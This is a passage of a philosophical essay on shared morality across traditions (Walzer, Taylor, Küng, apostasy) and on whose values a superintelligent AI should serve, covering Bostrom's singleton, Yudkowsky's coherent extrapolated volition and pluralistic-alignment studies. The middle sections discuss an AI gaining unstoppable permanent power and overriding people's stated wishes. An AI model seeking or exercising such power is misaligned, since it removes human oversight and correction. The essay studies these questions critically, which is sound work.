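A greater difficulty is that different moralities can all permit something terrible. In 1700 most of the major religious and legal traditions permitted slavery in some form, so a list of what they all condemned would not have included it. Walzer can answer that no morality serves oppressors alone. In Exodus the Israelites cry out because of their bondage, so they already have some idea of a free life, and their complaint is as much a part of the moral world as Pharaoh's orders. On this view, the moral minimum includes what slaves could claim as well as what their masters had agreed to.

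That is a better minimum, but we can no longer find it just by comparing codes, because we also have to judge that the slave's claim is a good one. Walzer's principle for this is that people act immorally if they deny others the freedom they claim for themselves to shape their own lives and attachments. He admits that even reiterative universalism can be expressed as a covering law. His law is much shorter than the ones he opposes, but people who reject it would still have to live under it.

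### Agreeing on the rule but not the reason

The philosopher Charles Taylor develops Maritain's idea in *Conditions of an Unforced Consensus on Human Rights* (1996). He hopes that different civilisations can agree on norms of conduct while each justifies them from its own beliefs. The agreement would be unforced because nobody would have to adopt anyone else's reasons.

He separates two things that critics of Western rights often reject together. One is a legal form. "It is wrong to kill me" and "I have a right to life" forbid much the same acts, but a right belongs to somebody, who can help enforce it and in principle waive it. The other is a philosophy that gives great importance to individuals and their consent. A country might adopt the legal form and justify it by Buddhist teaching on non-violence, or accept much of the philosophy but protect people by other means.

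Taylor suggests, for example, that the Thai monarchy's moral authority could serve some of the functions that courts serve elsewhere. After soldiers shot protesters in Bangkok in 1992, King Bhumibol summoned the prime minister and the protesters' leader, and the violence stopped. But the same king approved a military coup in 2006, and Thais could not demand his help the way someone with a legal right can demand a hearing.

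Reasons also matter when people apply a rule to a new case. Suppose one country bans torture because pain is bad, and another because torture insults a being made in God's image. They will agree that the rack should be banned, but might disagree about a drug that makes prisoners talk without hurting them. A treaty can leave such questions open, but a world court that has to decide them will need to give its own reasons, and some peoples will find those reasons foreign.

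### A global ethic from the religions

The Swiss theologian Hans Küng looked for common values in the world's religions. He presented a Declaration Toward a Global Ethic at the Parliament of the World's Religions in Chicago in 1993 (Marshall, 2021, *Challenging Religion's Place in Global Affairs*). Its two basic principles are that every human being must be treated humanely and the golden rule, that we should treat others as we want them to treat us. Its four directives concern non-violence and respect for life, solidarity and a just economy, tolerance and truthfulness, and equal rights and partnership between men and women. In *Svjetski etos i njegova filozofska relevantnost*, the Slovenian philosopher Borut Ošlaj explains that Küng thought the religions already shared this morality, so he was not inventing a new one.

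That is doubtful. The last directive starts from an old rule against sexual immorality, which most religions share, and turns it into a demand for equality, which many long resisted. Münk reports a similar objection to the first directive, that traditional bans on killing had many exceptions and did not forbid harming people in general. He also notes that religions can use the same word for different rules. They all condemn unchastity, for instance, but some Western believers tolerate sex outside marriage, while a few countries may punish it by stoning.

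The German Catholic philosopher Robert Spaemann attacked the project in 1996, in an essay that Thiel has since used in comparing Küng to the Antichrist. Küng held that there could be no peace between nations without peace between religions. Spaemann answered that peoples with the same morality had often fought each other, and that religious dialogue before the Thirty Years' War had not prevented it. He also asked why a Christian who ignores Jesus should start to follow his teaching after learning that Muhammad taught the same thing. He doubted that a man who cheats on his wife would stop because a global ethic requires fidelity for the survival of mankind.

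Ošlaj replies that talks which end in war were never sincere dialogue, and that dialogue on Küng's terms could not end that way. This makes Küng's claim true by definition, so it gives no reason to expect actual talks to keep the peace. Ošlaj answers the point about motives better, by explaining that Küng hoped people who saw their own rules in another religion would respect its followers more, and did not expect a list to make anyone virtuous. That respect could well help when people fear their neighbours because they think them immoral, but not when two armies are fighting over territory.

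Spaemann's most basic objection was that Küng treated morality as a project with a purpose. Ošlaj answers that every morality is in some sense a means to a good life. But a believer who tells the truth because God commands it is not doing so to promote world peace, and may resent being told that this is her religion's purpose. Taylor's proposal avoids the problem because it does not require her to change her reasons.

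### Murder and leaving a religion

Every major tradition condemns murder. This is partly because "murder" means wrongful killing, but traditions have disagreed about which killings are wrong. Some have permitted duels or killing a daughter to save the family's honour, and states still disagree about executions. Taylor describes the agreement cautiously, saying that it is wrong everywhere to take human life, at least in some circumstances and for some categories of people.

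The agreement is still worth having. Hardly anyone now defends killing a harmless neighbour for his money, or wiping out a people. The day before the vote on the Universal Declaration, the General Assembly adopted the Genocide Convention, a binding treaty, with no abstentions. But the drafters had first removed political groups from those it protects, because the Soviet Union and several other states objected. A government that kills its opponents for their politics may therefore be guilty of other crimes, but not of genocide.

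Traditions disagree much more about leaving a religion. Classical Islamic jurists generally prescribed death for a Muslim man who gave up his faith and refused to return, and the law in several countries still allows this punishment. Other Muslims cite the Quran's statement that there is no compulsion in religion. Muslim governments also disagreed at the UN, where Saudi Arabia abstained but Pakistan's foreign minister, Muhammad Zafrullah Khan, defended the freedom to change one's religion, pointing out that Islam itself seeks converts.

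The Universal Declaration expressly includes the freedom to change one's religion. When states wrote a binding treaty on civil and political rights in 1966, they settled for a freedom "to have or to adopt" a religion of one's choice. A 1981 UN declaration against religious intolerance mentioned only a freedom to have one. The later texts did not take the right away, but a government that punishes converts would find them easier to accept. In a 2004 speech reprinted in *Die Ökologie des Menschen* (Benedikt XVI., 2012), Joseph Ratzinger, who became Pope Benedict XVI the following year, observed that Islam had defined its own catalogue of human rights. The catalogue that Muslim states adopted in Cairo in 1990 includes no right to leave Islam.

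Religious communities can come to accept religious freedom for reasons drawn from their own traditions. In 1864 Pope Pius IX condemned the idea that everyone is free to choose the religion he judges true by reason. In 1965 the Second Vatican Council endorsed religious freedom, arguing from the dignity of the person and from the Christian teaching that faith must be free. This is what Taylor means by an unforced consensus, but the change took a century, and converts elsewhere need protection now.

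### Short lists and long ones

A list of demands that all traditions accept will be short. If each of ten traditions has a 90% chance of accepting any given demand, independently of the others, all ten will accept about 35% of the demands, so a list of 20 will shrink to about seven. With fifty traditions, there is a 90% chance that none of the 20 will be accepted by all. In fact, traditions borrow from one another and deal with similar problems, so they agree more than this, but mainly about the few things that no society can do without.

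Negotiators can agree on a longer list of shared values by wording it more vaguely. The Asian governments at Bangkok did this when they accepted universal rights subject to regional particularities, and so did the states that settled for a freedom "to have or to adopt" a religion. Such wording leaves more undecided, because someone has to determine later what it requires.

A world authority that enforced only Walzer's minimum could act against massacres and slavery. It could not use that minimum to settle the dispute over the Makah whale hunt, since some traditions honour the hunter and others pity the whale. It could leave the Makah to decide for themselves, as Walzer would probably prefer. The homogeneity argument would be a weak objection to such an authority.

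The same solution works less well for the lawyer. The Universal Declaration gives everyone equal access to public service, which would help her become a judge, but Kazanistan's rulers would not agree to that, and Rawls's shorter list of human rights does not require it. A convert may be in much more danger. If the authority lets each people decide the matter, the majority she is trying to escape will decide it for her. The traditions do not agree that she may leave, so a list of what they share cannot protect her. Walzer's principle might, because he says that the argument for letting a people shape its own life also applies to individuals.

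## Whose values a superintelligent AI should serve

Some writers on AI expect someone to build a superintelligent system, meaning one far more capable than humans at almost everything, and think it could become more powerful than any state. Whoever chose its goals would then decide whose values the rules for everyone would reflect, perhaps permanently. A convert who loses her case before a world court can hope that a later court will decide differently, since judges retire and majorities change, but these writers worry that a superintelligent ruler would never be replaced.

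### Goals as a constitution

A world with one ruler of any kind is usually called a "singleton". *What is a Singleton?* (Bostrom, 2005) defines it as a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level. The agency can prevent any threat to its own existence and supremacy, and it effectively controls major features of its domain, such as taxes and territory. A world republic, a world dictatorship, or a superintelligent machine that nobody could stop would each be a singleton. Even a moral code could be one if it were universal, self-enforcing, and specific enough about what people should do.

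A superintelligent AI might rule very differently from a government. Bostrom imagines one that people hardly notice, because it only enforces a few background conditions such as security. It could also maintain a variety of societies. Walzer expected a world state to make its peoples alike partly because it would need their loyalty. An AI that nobody could overthrow would not need anyone's loyalty, so this part of his argument would not apply to it.

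The tyranny argument is stronger if the ruler is a superintelligent AI, because a machine would not grow old and leave its power to milder successors. Bostrom thinks a singleton with good enough surveillance might last forever. Its goals would then determine both how it ruled and whether anyone could change the rules.

Bostrom, Dafoe and Flynn (2018), in *Public Policy and Superintelligent AI*, point out that the first superintelligent AI, or whoever controls it, might gain a large enough lead to determine the whole future. They imagine a little girl in a village in Azerbaijan who has never heard of AI. She would share the risk, so they think it is only fair that she also share the benefits. They calculate that if the world economy grew to 50 to 75 times its 2017 size, 5% of output would be enough to pay everyone $40,000 a year.

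This is about whose interests count, not whose values set the rules. The girl could receive her $40,000 from a system that forbade her religion. Bostrom and colleagues do give a reason to spread power as well as money, which is that most people would rather be sure of controlling their own life than have a 10% chance of controlling ten lives and a 90% chance of controlling none. So while nobody knows who will build the system, nearly everyone has a reason to want some guaranteed control over their own affairs. But a singleton's goals would also affect what people share, and these writers do not say whose values should decide that.

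### Coherent extrapolated volition

The best-known answer is in Yudkowsky (2004), in *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*. Yudkowsky did not want programmers to give a superintelligent AI a list of moral principles, because they might choose the wrong ones and leave later generations unable to correct them. Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, a later account of the proposal, gives the example of the ancient Greeks, who might have told such a machine to seek glorious deaths in battle. Coherent extrapolated volition, or CEV, would instead have the AI work out what people would agree in wanting if they knew more and thought longer. It has five steps:

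1. The AI models the mind of every living person. These people are the extrapolation base.
2. It predicts what each of them would want with more knowledge and more time to think. If Fred asks for box A because he believes it contains a diamond, but the diamond is in box B, he would want box B.
3. It predicts what they would want if they were more like the people they wish they were. Suppose Fred wants to kill Steve out of hatred but also sincerely wants to stop hating people. His wish to kill Steve then drops out.
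4. It allows for the ways in which people would influence one another if they "had grown up farther together".
5. It compares the resulting wishes and acts only where they agree.

Agreement would depend on how strong and clear people's wishes are as well as how many people hold them, so Yudkowsky thought a strong preference held by 10% of humanity might block a weak and confused one held by 60%. Preventing something would require less agreement than bringing it about. He also wanted the AI to give less weight to wishes that it would find hard to explain to the people who supposedly have them, especially when those wishes call for positive action. If people's wishes were too chaotic to predict, he wanted the AI to shut down safely.

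Yudkowsky meant CEV as a starting point, not a permanent government. The extrapolated wishes might be to replace it with a legislature, a constitution or something nobody has thought of. If they were to keep it, he suggested that it should choose a small set of background rules rather than manage the details of people's lives. These rules would work like laws of nature. One of the present rules is that people age and die, which he would gladly change. He thought everyone should be able to learn all the rules in a reasonable time.

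Peoples could live very differently under a few such rules, but the rules would not be neutral between them. If nobody aged, a people whose land and offices pass to the young when the old die would have to reorganise its whole society. Yudkowsky also left these rules out of the starting program because they were guesses and might be hard to remove later.

He left out a bill of rights for similar reasons. He said that if he wrote down ten rights, he would get at least three wrong. He expected people's extrapolated wishes to produce a better list, but the program would not guarantee one. The convert could therefore lose under CEV if enough people, after learning and reflecting, still firmly wanted to punish her for leaving her religion.

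### Why everyone has a vote

Yudkowsky gives several reasons for starting from all humankind, including that programmers are "ordinary shmucks" who deserve no larger vote than anyone else. Someone might object that a man called Dennis thinks it is fair for Dennis to own the world. Yudkowsky replies that he will delete the speaker's name from any advice before reading it, so Dennis has to propose a general policy.

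Yudkowsky then imagines al-Qaeda programmers clever enough to build the system and cautious enough to fear their own mistakes. They ask themselves what they would advise an atheistic American Jew to do if he were building it. He would never agree to extrapolate the wishes of Muslims alone, so they would advise him to include everybody. Yudkowsky thinks both sides should follow the advice they would give their enemies.

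Another reason to include everyone is to avoid giving people a motive to fight over whose values the AI starts from. If one country planned to extrapolate only its own citizens' values, every other country would have a reason to sabotage the project or race to finish first. Arbital adds that including everyone alive is a simple rule that people can agree on before anyone knows what the system will do.

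These arguments make it hard to defend favouring oneself, but they do not establish that each person should have an equal vote. The rule "give every people one vote", for example, also names no individual. A commenter on Arbital lists other rules that people could propose in good faith, such as weighting everyone by their present influence or counting everyone who has ever lived. The commenter also doubts that equal votes would keep the peace, because almost every researcher, investor and regulator would lose much of their influence. The dispute over voting weights in international bodies would therefore recur over how the AI should weigh people's values.

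Yudkowsky has a better argument in his reply to people who would give each individual a separate wish. A system that starts from everyone's shared wishes can later hand decisions to individuals, but one that starts with separate individuals has no way to revise the rules between them. The same argument applies to peoples. If the programmers gave each people its own AI, they would first have to decide whether the Kurds were a people and who owned which territory, and their decisions might be final. A system based on everyone's shared wishes could still divide power among peoples later. But it could also merge them, and a people that had dissolved could not easily re-form.

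### Two questions for three peoples

Suppose the world contains three peoples, with 60 million, 30 million and 10 million members, who must decide whether an AI should stop anyone from releasing an engineered plague. Most members of the two larger peoples say yes. The smallest people says no, because its members believe a rumour that disease inspectors spread disease. The AI predicts that if everyone knew the facts, including that the rumour is false, 99% of each people would want the plague stopped. It therefore acts, even though the smallest people told it not to.

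The other question is whether to ban whaling. The smallest people hunts whales, the largest dislikes the practice, and the third does not care. All three now know the same facts about whales, but they still disagree. Yudkowsky gives no formula for weighing wishes, so suppose the AI multiplies the number of individuals who hold a wish by its strength on a scale from 1 to 10. If the largest people opposes whaling with a strength of 1, and the hunters want to continue with a strength of 6, each side totals 60 million. The wishes cancel out, and the AI does not impose a ban.

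If learning about whales' minds had raised the largest people's opposition to 3, that people's total would be 180 million. Yudkowsky wanted blocking agreement to be easier than creating it, but he does not say how much easier, so the hunters might still win.

When the AI leaves a question alone, someone else has to settle it. Arbital uses the example of pizza toppings, which people can choose for themselves without bothering anyone. But with whaling, the largest people could send its navy to stop the hunt. The hunters would be safe only if all three peoples also agreed on who decides, such as by a rule that each people governs its own waters. A small people may therefore need a general agreement to leave such disputes to the people concerned more than it needs to win the argument about whales.

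### What extrapolation could do to a people

Yudkowsky asks whether Fred, a hunter-gatherer from some imaginary islands, would recognise a future self who had learned much more about the universe and rejected many of the islanders' beliefs. A defender of particular peoples would ask the same about the islanders as a group. If each of them, on reflection, no longer wanted what made them a people, CEV would give no reason to preserve their way of life.

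If a man is loyal to his nation only because he thinks foreigners are less intelligent, that loyalty would not be worth keeping once he learned the truth. But many attachments do not depend on a mistake. A Basque who knew every fact about every language could still want her grandchildren to speak Basque, because her parents spoke it to her.

Growing up farther together is a bigger threat than learning facts to groups like the Old Colony Mennonites, who moved from country to country to avoid growing up together with everyone else. CEV gives them a partial defence, because each person's wishes are supposed to include only what that person would want included. A Mennonite might therefore refuse to let outsiders' influence count. But the AI would have to predict whether she would refuse, and its prediction might already depend on how much outside influence the AI had assumed.

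CEV also raises a problem of consent. People who freely assimilate into a larger neighbour have chosen to do so, whereas under CEV the AI would act on a prediction that they would choose to assimilate after years of reflection that never took place. Yudkowsky accepts a version of this worry between human beings, and would not believe a politician who claimed to follow Fred's real wishes while Fred protested, though he thinks a machine that could predict people accurately calls for different precautions. His preference for background rules and for extra caution about positive action would reduce the danger to the islanders, but would not give them a right to refuse.

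CEV also counts individuals rather than peoples. A group of 40,000 in a world of eight billion would be one in every 200,000 people counted. Its strong wishes could still prevail where others were indifferent. The group would be in most danger where many others strongly wanted to change it.

Yudkowsky suggests that hatreds between peoples would tend to cancel out, as when Israelis hate Palestinians and Palestinians hate Israelis, while the wishes of people who love everyone would add up. But hatreds cancel only if their totals are about equal. If 100 million people hated a minority of one million, and each member of the minority hated them back just as much, 99% of the majority's hatred would be left over. The minority would have to rely on extrapolation to weaken that hatred, or on a rule that lets strong opposition block harm.

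Weighting wishes by their strength carries a danger of its own. One way to settle disagreements is to let everyone's representatives bargain, and to pick one at random to decide if they fail to agree. In a 2023 note on Arbital, Yudkowsky accepts an objection to this from Thomas Cederborg. Suppose 1% of people really want to create a hell for everyone else, and that hell would be 100 times as bad as the best outcome is good. If the best outcome is worth 1, failing to agree is worth at most

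0.99 × 1 − 0.01 × 100 = −0.01

to the other 99%. That is worse than getting nothing, so the 1% could demand almost all the world's resources in return for doing no harm. Yudkowsky agreed that this was reason enough not to start from such a lottery, and added that CEV probably wasn't a good thing for unenhanced human beings to attempt anyway.

### Fewer people or more minds

Some people would rather start from a smaller group, such as scientists or those known for their wisdom. This would be simpler and would reduce the risk of cruel or selfish people controlling the result. Yudkowsky replies that someone would have to define wisdom, and that programmers who did so would be taking over the world by proxy. If the wisest people are not good enough as they are, the AI would have to extrapolate their values too, and then he sees no reason to leave out everyone else. A group of admired scientists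 would also come mostly from a few rich countries, so choosing them would mean favoring some peoples over others.

But he admits that a majority might still want something terrible after reflection. Arbital proposes a safeguard for the case in which 90% of humanity would happily allow people to own artificial beings who can suffer. The AI would also extrapolate the wishes of the project's contributors as a group, which could be used to veto the result but not to edit it. After a veto, the AI would try again without the parts of people's wishes that involve ignoring everyone else if they had the power to. The contributors would probably come from a few countries as well, so some peoples would have a veto that others lacked. That is much less power than writing the rules, but more than the equal vote that Yudkowsky promised.

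Others want to add animals, dead people or future artificial minds. Arbital answers that if human beings would care about animals on reflection, their extrapolated wishes will protect animals anyway. By the same reasoning, a project could extrapolate only men's wishes and trust men to care about women. Arbital acknowledges that the argument could also justify including only the project's contributors. Its main reply is that animals are not taking part in the project and cannot withdraw their support.

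An uncontacted tribe in the Amazon cannot withdraw its support either, yet Arbital includes such tribes, partly because ignoring living people would be unkind and partly to keep the rule simple. The unkindness seems to be the better reason, and it might apply to animals too. If people counted only because they could cause trouble, the weakest peoples would be the first to lose their votes.

### Pluralism in present systems

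AI companies also have to choose values for systems that are not singletons. Many train language models by asking people to compare answers and rewarding the model for the kind people prefer. If 60% of these people favour one answer to a moral question, the model may learn to give it almost every time, leaving the other 40% with little influence on what it says. Pluralistic alignment is research on making AI systems represent several sets of values instead of one average.

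Kazeev and Phan (2026), in *Position*, describe three approaches from earlier research. If someone asks whether adult children should house their elderly parents, a model could set out the range of reasonable views or reply from a perspective the user requests. It could also give each answer as often as people in some population do, saying yes 70% of the time if 70% of them would.

In *Societal and technological progress as sewing an ever-growing, ever-changing, patchy, and polychrome quilt* (2025), Joel Leibo of Google DeepMind and his colleagues dispute an assumption that they think most work on alignment shares, which they call the axiom of rational convergence. According to this axiom, rational people who kept talking under ideal conditions would eventually agree on a single ethics. Leibo and his colleagues doubt this and would treat lasting disagreement as normal. They therefore argue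 that AI systems should fit the context and the community they serve, keep adapting, and answer to many centres of authority. The aim would be to manage conflict rather than to unite everyone morally.

This does only limited damage to CEV, because Yudkowsky also thought it unlikely that there was a single theory of ethics for everyone to discover. CEV needs people to agree about some things, such as plagues, and can leave the rest alone. But if reflection hardly reduced disagreement, CEV would do very little, and other arrangements would have to settle most disputes. The approach of Leibo and colleagues has the opposite difficulty, because even if each community sets its own standards, someone must decide what happens to a member who rejects them.

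LaCroix (2026), in *Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem*, argues that aligning AI with "the values of humanity" is impossible at any useful level of detail. As the number of people grows, the values they all share shrink to almost none, and those that remain, such as justice or welfare, are too abstract to determine what a machine should do. LaCroix also expects alignment to get harder as systems become more general, spread to more places and affect more kinds of people. By that reasoning, a singleton would be the hardest system to align.

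The claim is convincing for a complete set of values but too strong for a short list. Almost everyone wants humanity to survive, and "do not release this virus" is specific enough for a machine to follow. Like the moral minimum that different traditions share, such a list would leave most questions open. LaCroix concludes that people need institutions to settle those questions, and that they should ask whether any system is aligned enough, for whom, and what must be given up to align it.

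### A fixed floor

Kazeev and Phan think the search for diverse values can go too far. They cite surveys in which about 30% of adults worldwide say that a child needs physical punishment to be raised properly, and a report that 67 countries criminalise consensual same-sex acts. A model that faithfully represented every population would have to endorse such views where they were common. They want a fixed minimum standard instead. A model should aim for competence, which means solving people's real problems, while remaining accurate, honest and lawful. Beyond that, it could adapt to local custom in its manners and in its advice on questions where reasonable people differ, such as how much grown children owe their parents.

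They anticipate the objection that this floor is a product of the modern West. They accept that their defence comes from a tradition, but argue that each part of the floor can be tested against something other than anyone's preferences. For example, we can check a statement's accuracy against the facts and judge the competence of advice by its results. That is a good answer for accuracy and competence. It also explains why they would not let even CEV override the floor. If reflective human beings approved of kindly lies, a CEV system would tell such lies, but a system with their floor would not.

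The floor may not do everything Kazeev and Phan want. They say it would keep an AI from endorsing caste segregation, and accuracy does rule out the claim that lower castes are naturally inferior. But where segregation was legal, someone could support it openly without stating any falsehood. The floor also wouldn't protect the convert if the law punished leaving her religion and courts applied it predictably. Kazeev and Phan treat unjust laws as a separate problem, but protecting her would require a value beyond the four in their floor, such as freedom of conscience, and no outside test can show that everyone must accept that value.

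### Communities and categories

Yao, Hwang and colleagues (2026), in *Whose Values, Which Contexts, and What Signals?*, propose aligning AI with the values of cultural communities, a level between the individual and humanity. They argue that aligning AI with each user separately takes a lot of resources, and that a person's preferences alone cannot show how she should behave towards others. Someone who wants advice on refusing an invitation from her boss, for example, needs to know what her colleagues expect.

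This is close to treating peoples as the parties to a global order, and it has some of the same problems. A user may belong to two communities or be trying to leave one. Advice that fits a community's expectations could help her keep her job, but could also mislead her into thinking everyone around her agrees with rules that many privately dislike.

Mushkani (2026), in *AI Pluralism and the Worlds It Misses*, warns that a system can look plural while flattening people's differences. In one of his examples, people from 30 community organisations helped to train a model to draw inclusive public spaces. They proposed 634 concepts, which workshops reduced to six criteria, including safety and comfort. Participants then made 37,710 comparisons between images, and majority votes turned these into simple preferences for training. The model's pictures became more popular, but people still often preferred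 neither of the two images they saw. That could mean that they disagreed about what safety was or that a picture could not show it, but a method that has to pick a winner does not record which.

The same could happen with whaling. A model might present five opinions on whether the Makah hunt is humane and still frame the issue as humaneness, when some Makah would say the issue is their relationship with the whale. Mushkani accepts that every AI system has to simplify, but he wants the people affected to be able to challenge its categories as well as its answers. They would then have a say in how the system describes their way of life before anyone counts their votes about it.

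### Measuring the values of language models

*Cultural bias and cultural alignment of large language models* (Yan Tao and colleagues, 2024) compared five OpenAI models' answers to questions from international values surveys with those of people in more than a hundred countries and territories. All five models gave answers closest to those of English-speaking and Protestant European countries. Telling the three newest models to answer as someone from a particular country brought their answers closer to that country's for 71–81% of the countries and territories. The models are now old, but the study shows that an AI system offered worldwide can, by default, reflect the values of a small part of the world.

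Yao and colleagues tested whether newer models can stand in for members of a culture. They recruited more than 700 people of various ages, regions and ethnic groups in China, Japan, South Korea and Singapore, with over 150 from each country. The participants filled in standard questionnaires about their values and answered questions about realistic situations, such as family obligations. The researchers then had language models play members of the same communities and compared their answers with the participants'.

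Models represented a community better when told which culture to imitate, but even small random groups of real participants did so better still. The imitations varied less than real people did. They also tended to resemble adults aged 18 to 44 more than older adults, and in Singapore they matched the Chinese, Malay and Indian communities better than smaller groups such as Eurasians.

Among the human participants, differences between groups within a culture were nearly as large as differences between cultures, at 0.306 and 0.354 on the researchers' scale. This is a problem for assigning each people a single set of values, because an average for Japan may describe many Japanese people badly. But all four cultures are Asian, and three share a Confucian history, so the differences between cultures might be larger in a worldwide sample.

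The study also shows how difficult CEV's predictions would be. A person's answers to a general questionnaire predicted which of two values she would put first in a concrete situation only about 53% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. People's conclusions also don't reveal their reasons. One participant in Singapore and one in China both wanted to hold media companies responsible for misinformation, but the participant in Singapore cared mainly about accuracy and the one in China about social order. A superintelligent AI would presumably predict people much better than a questionnaire does, but it would need to know far more about them than the answers they give.

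Yao and colleagues asked participants what they valued and what they thought their community expected. In almost every culture examined, the models' imitations of people were closer to the expectations than to the participants' own values. Governments that speak for a culture often also treat what people think is expected of them as what they value. This does most harm to people who disagree in private, such as a woman who has stopped believing in her religion but has told nobody. A system that learned her people's values from what they say in public would count her among those who want to stop her from leaving the religion.
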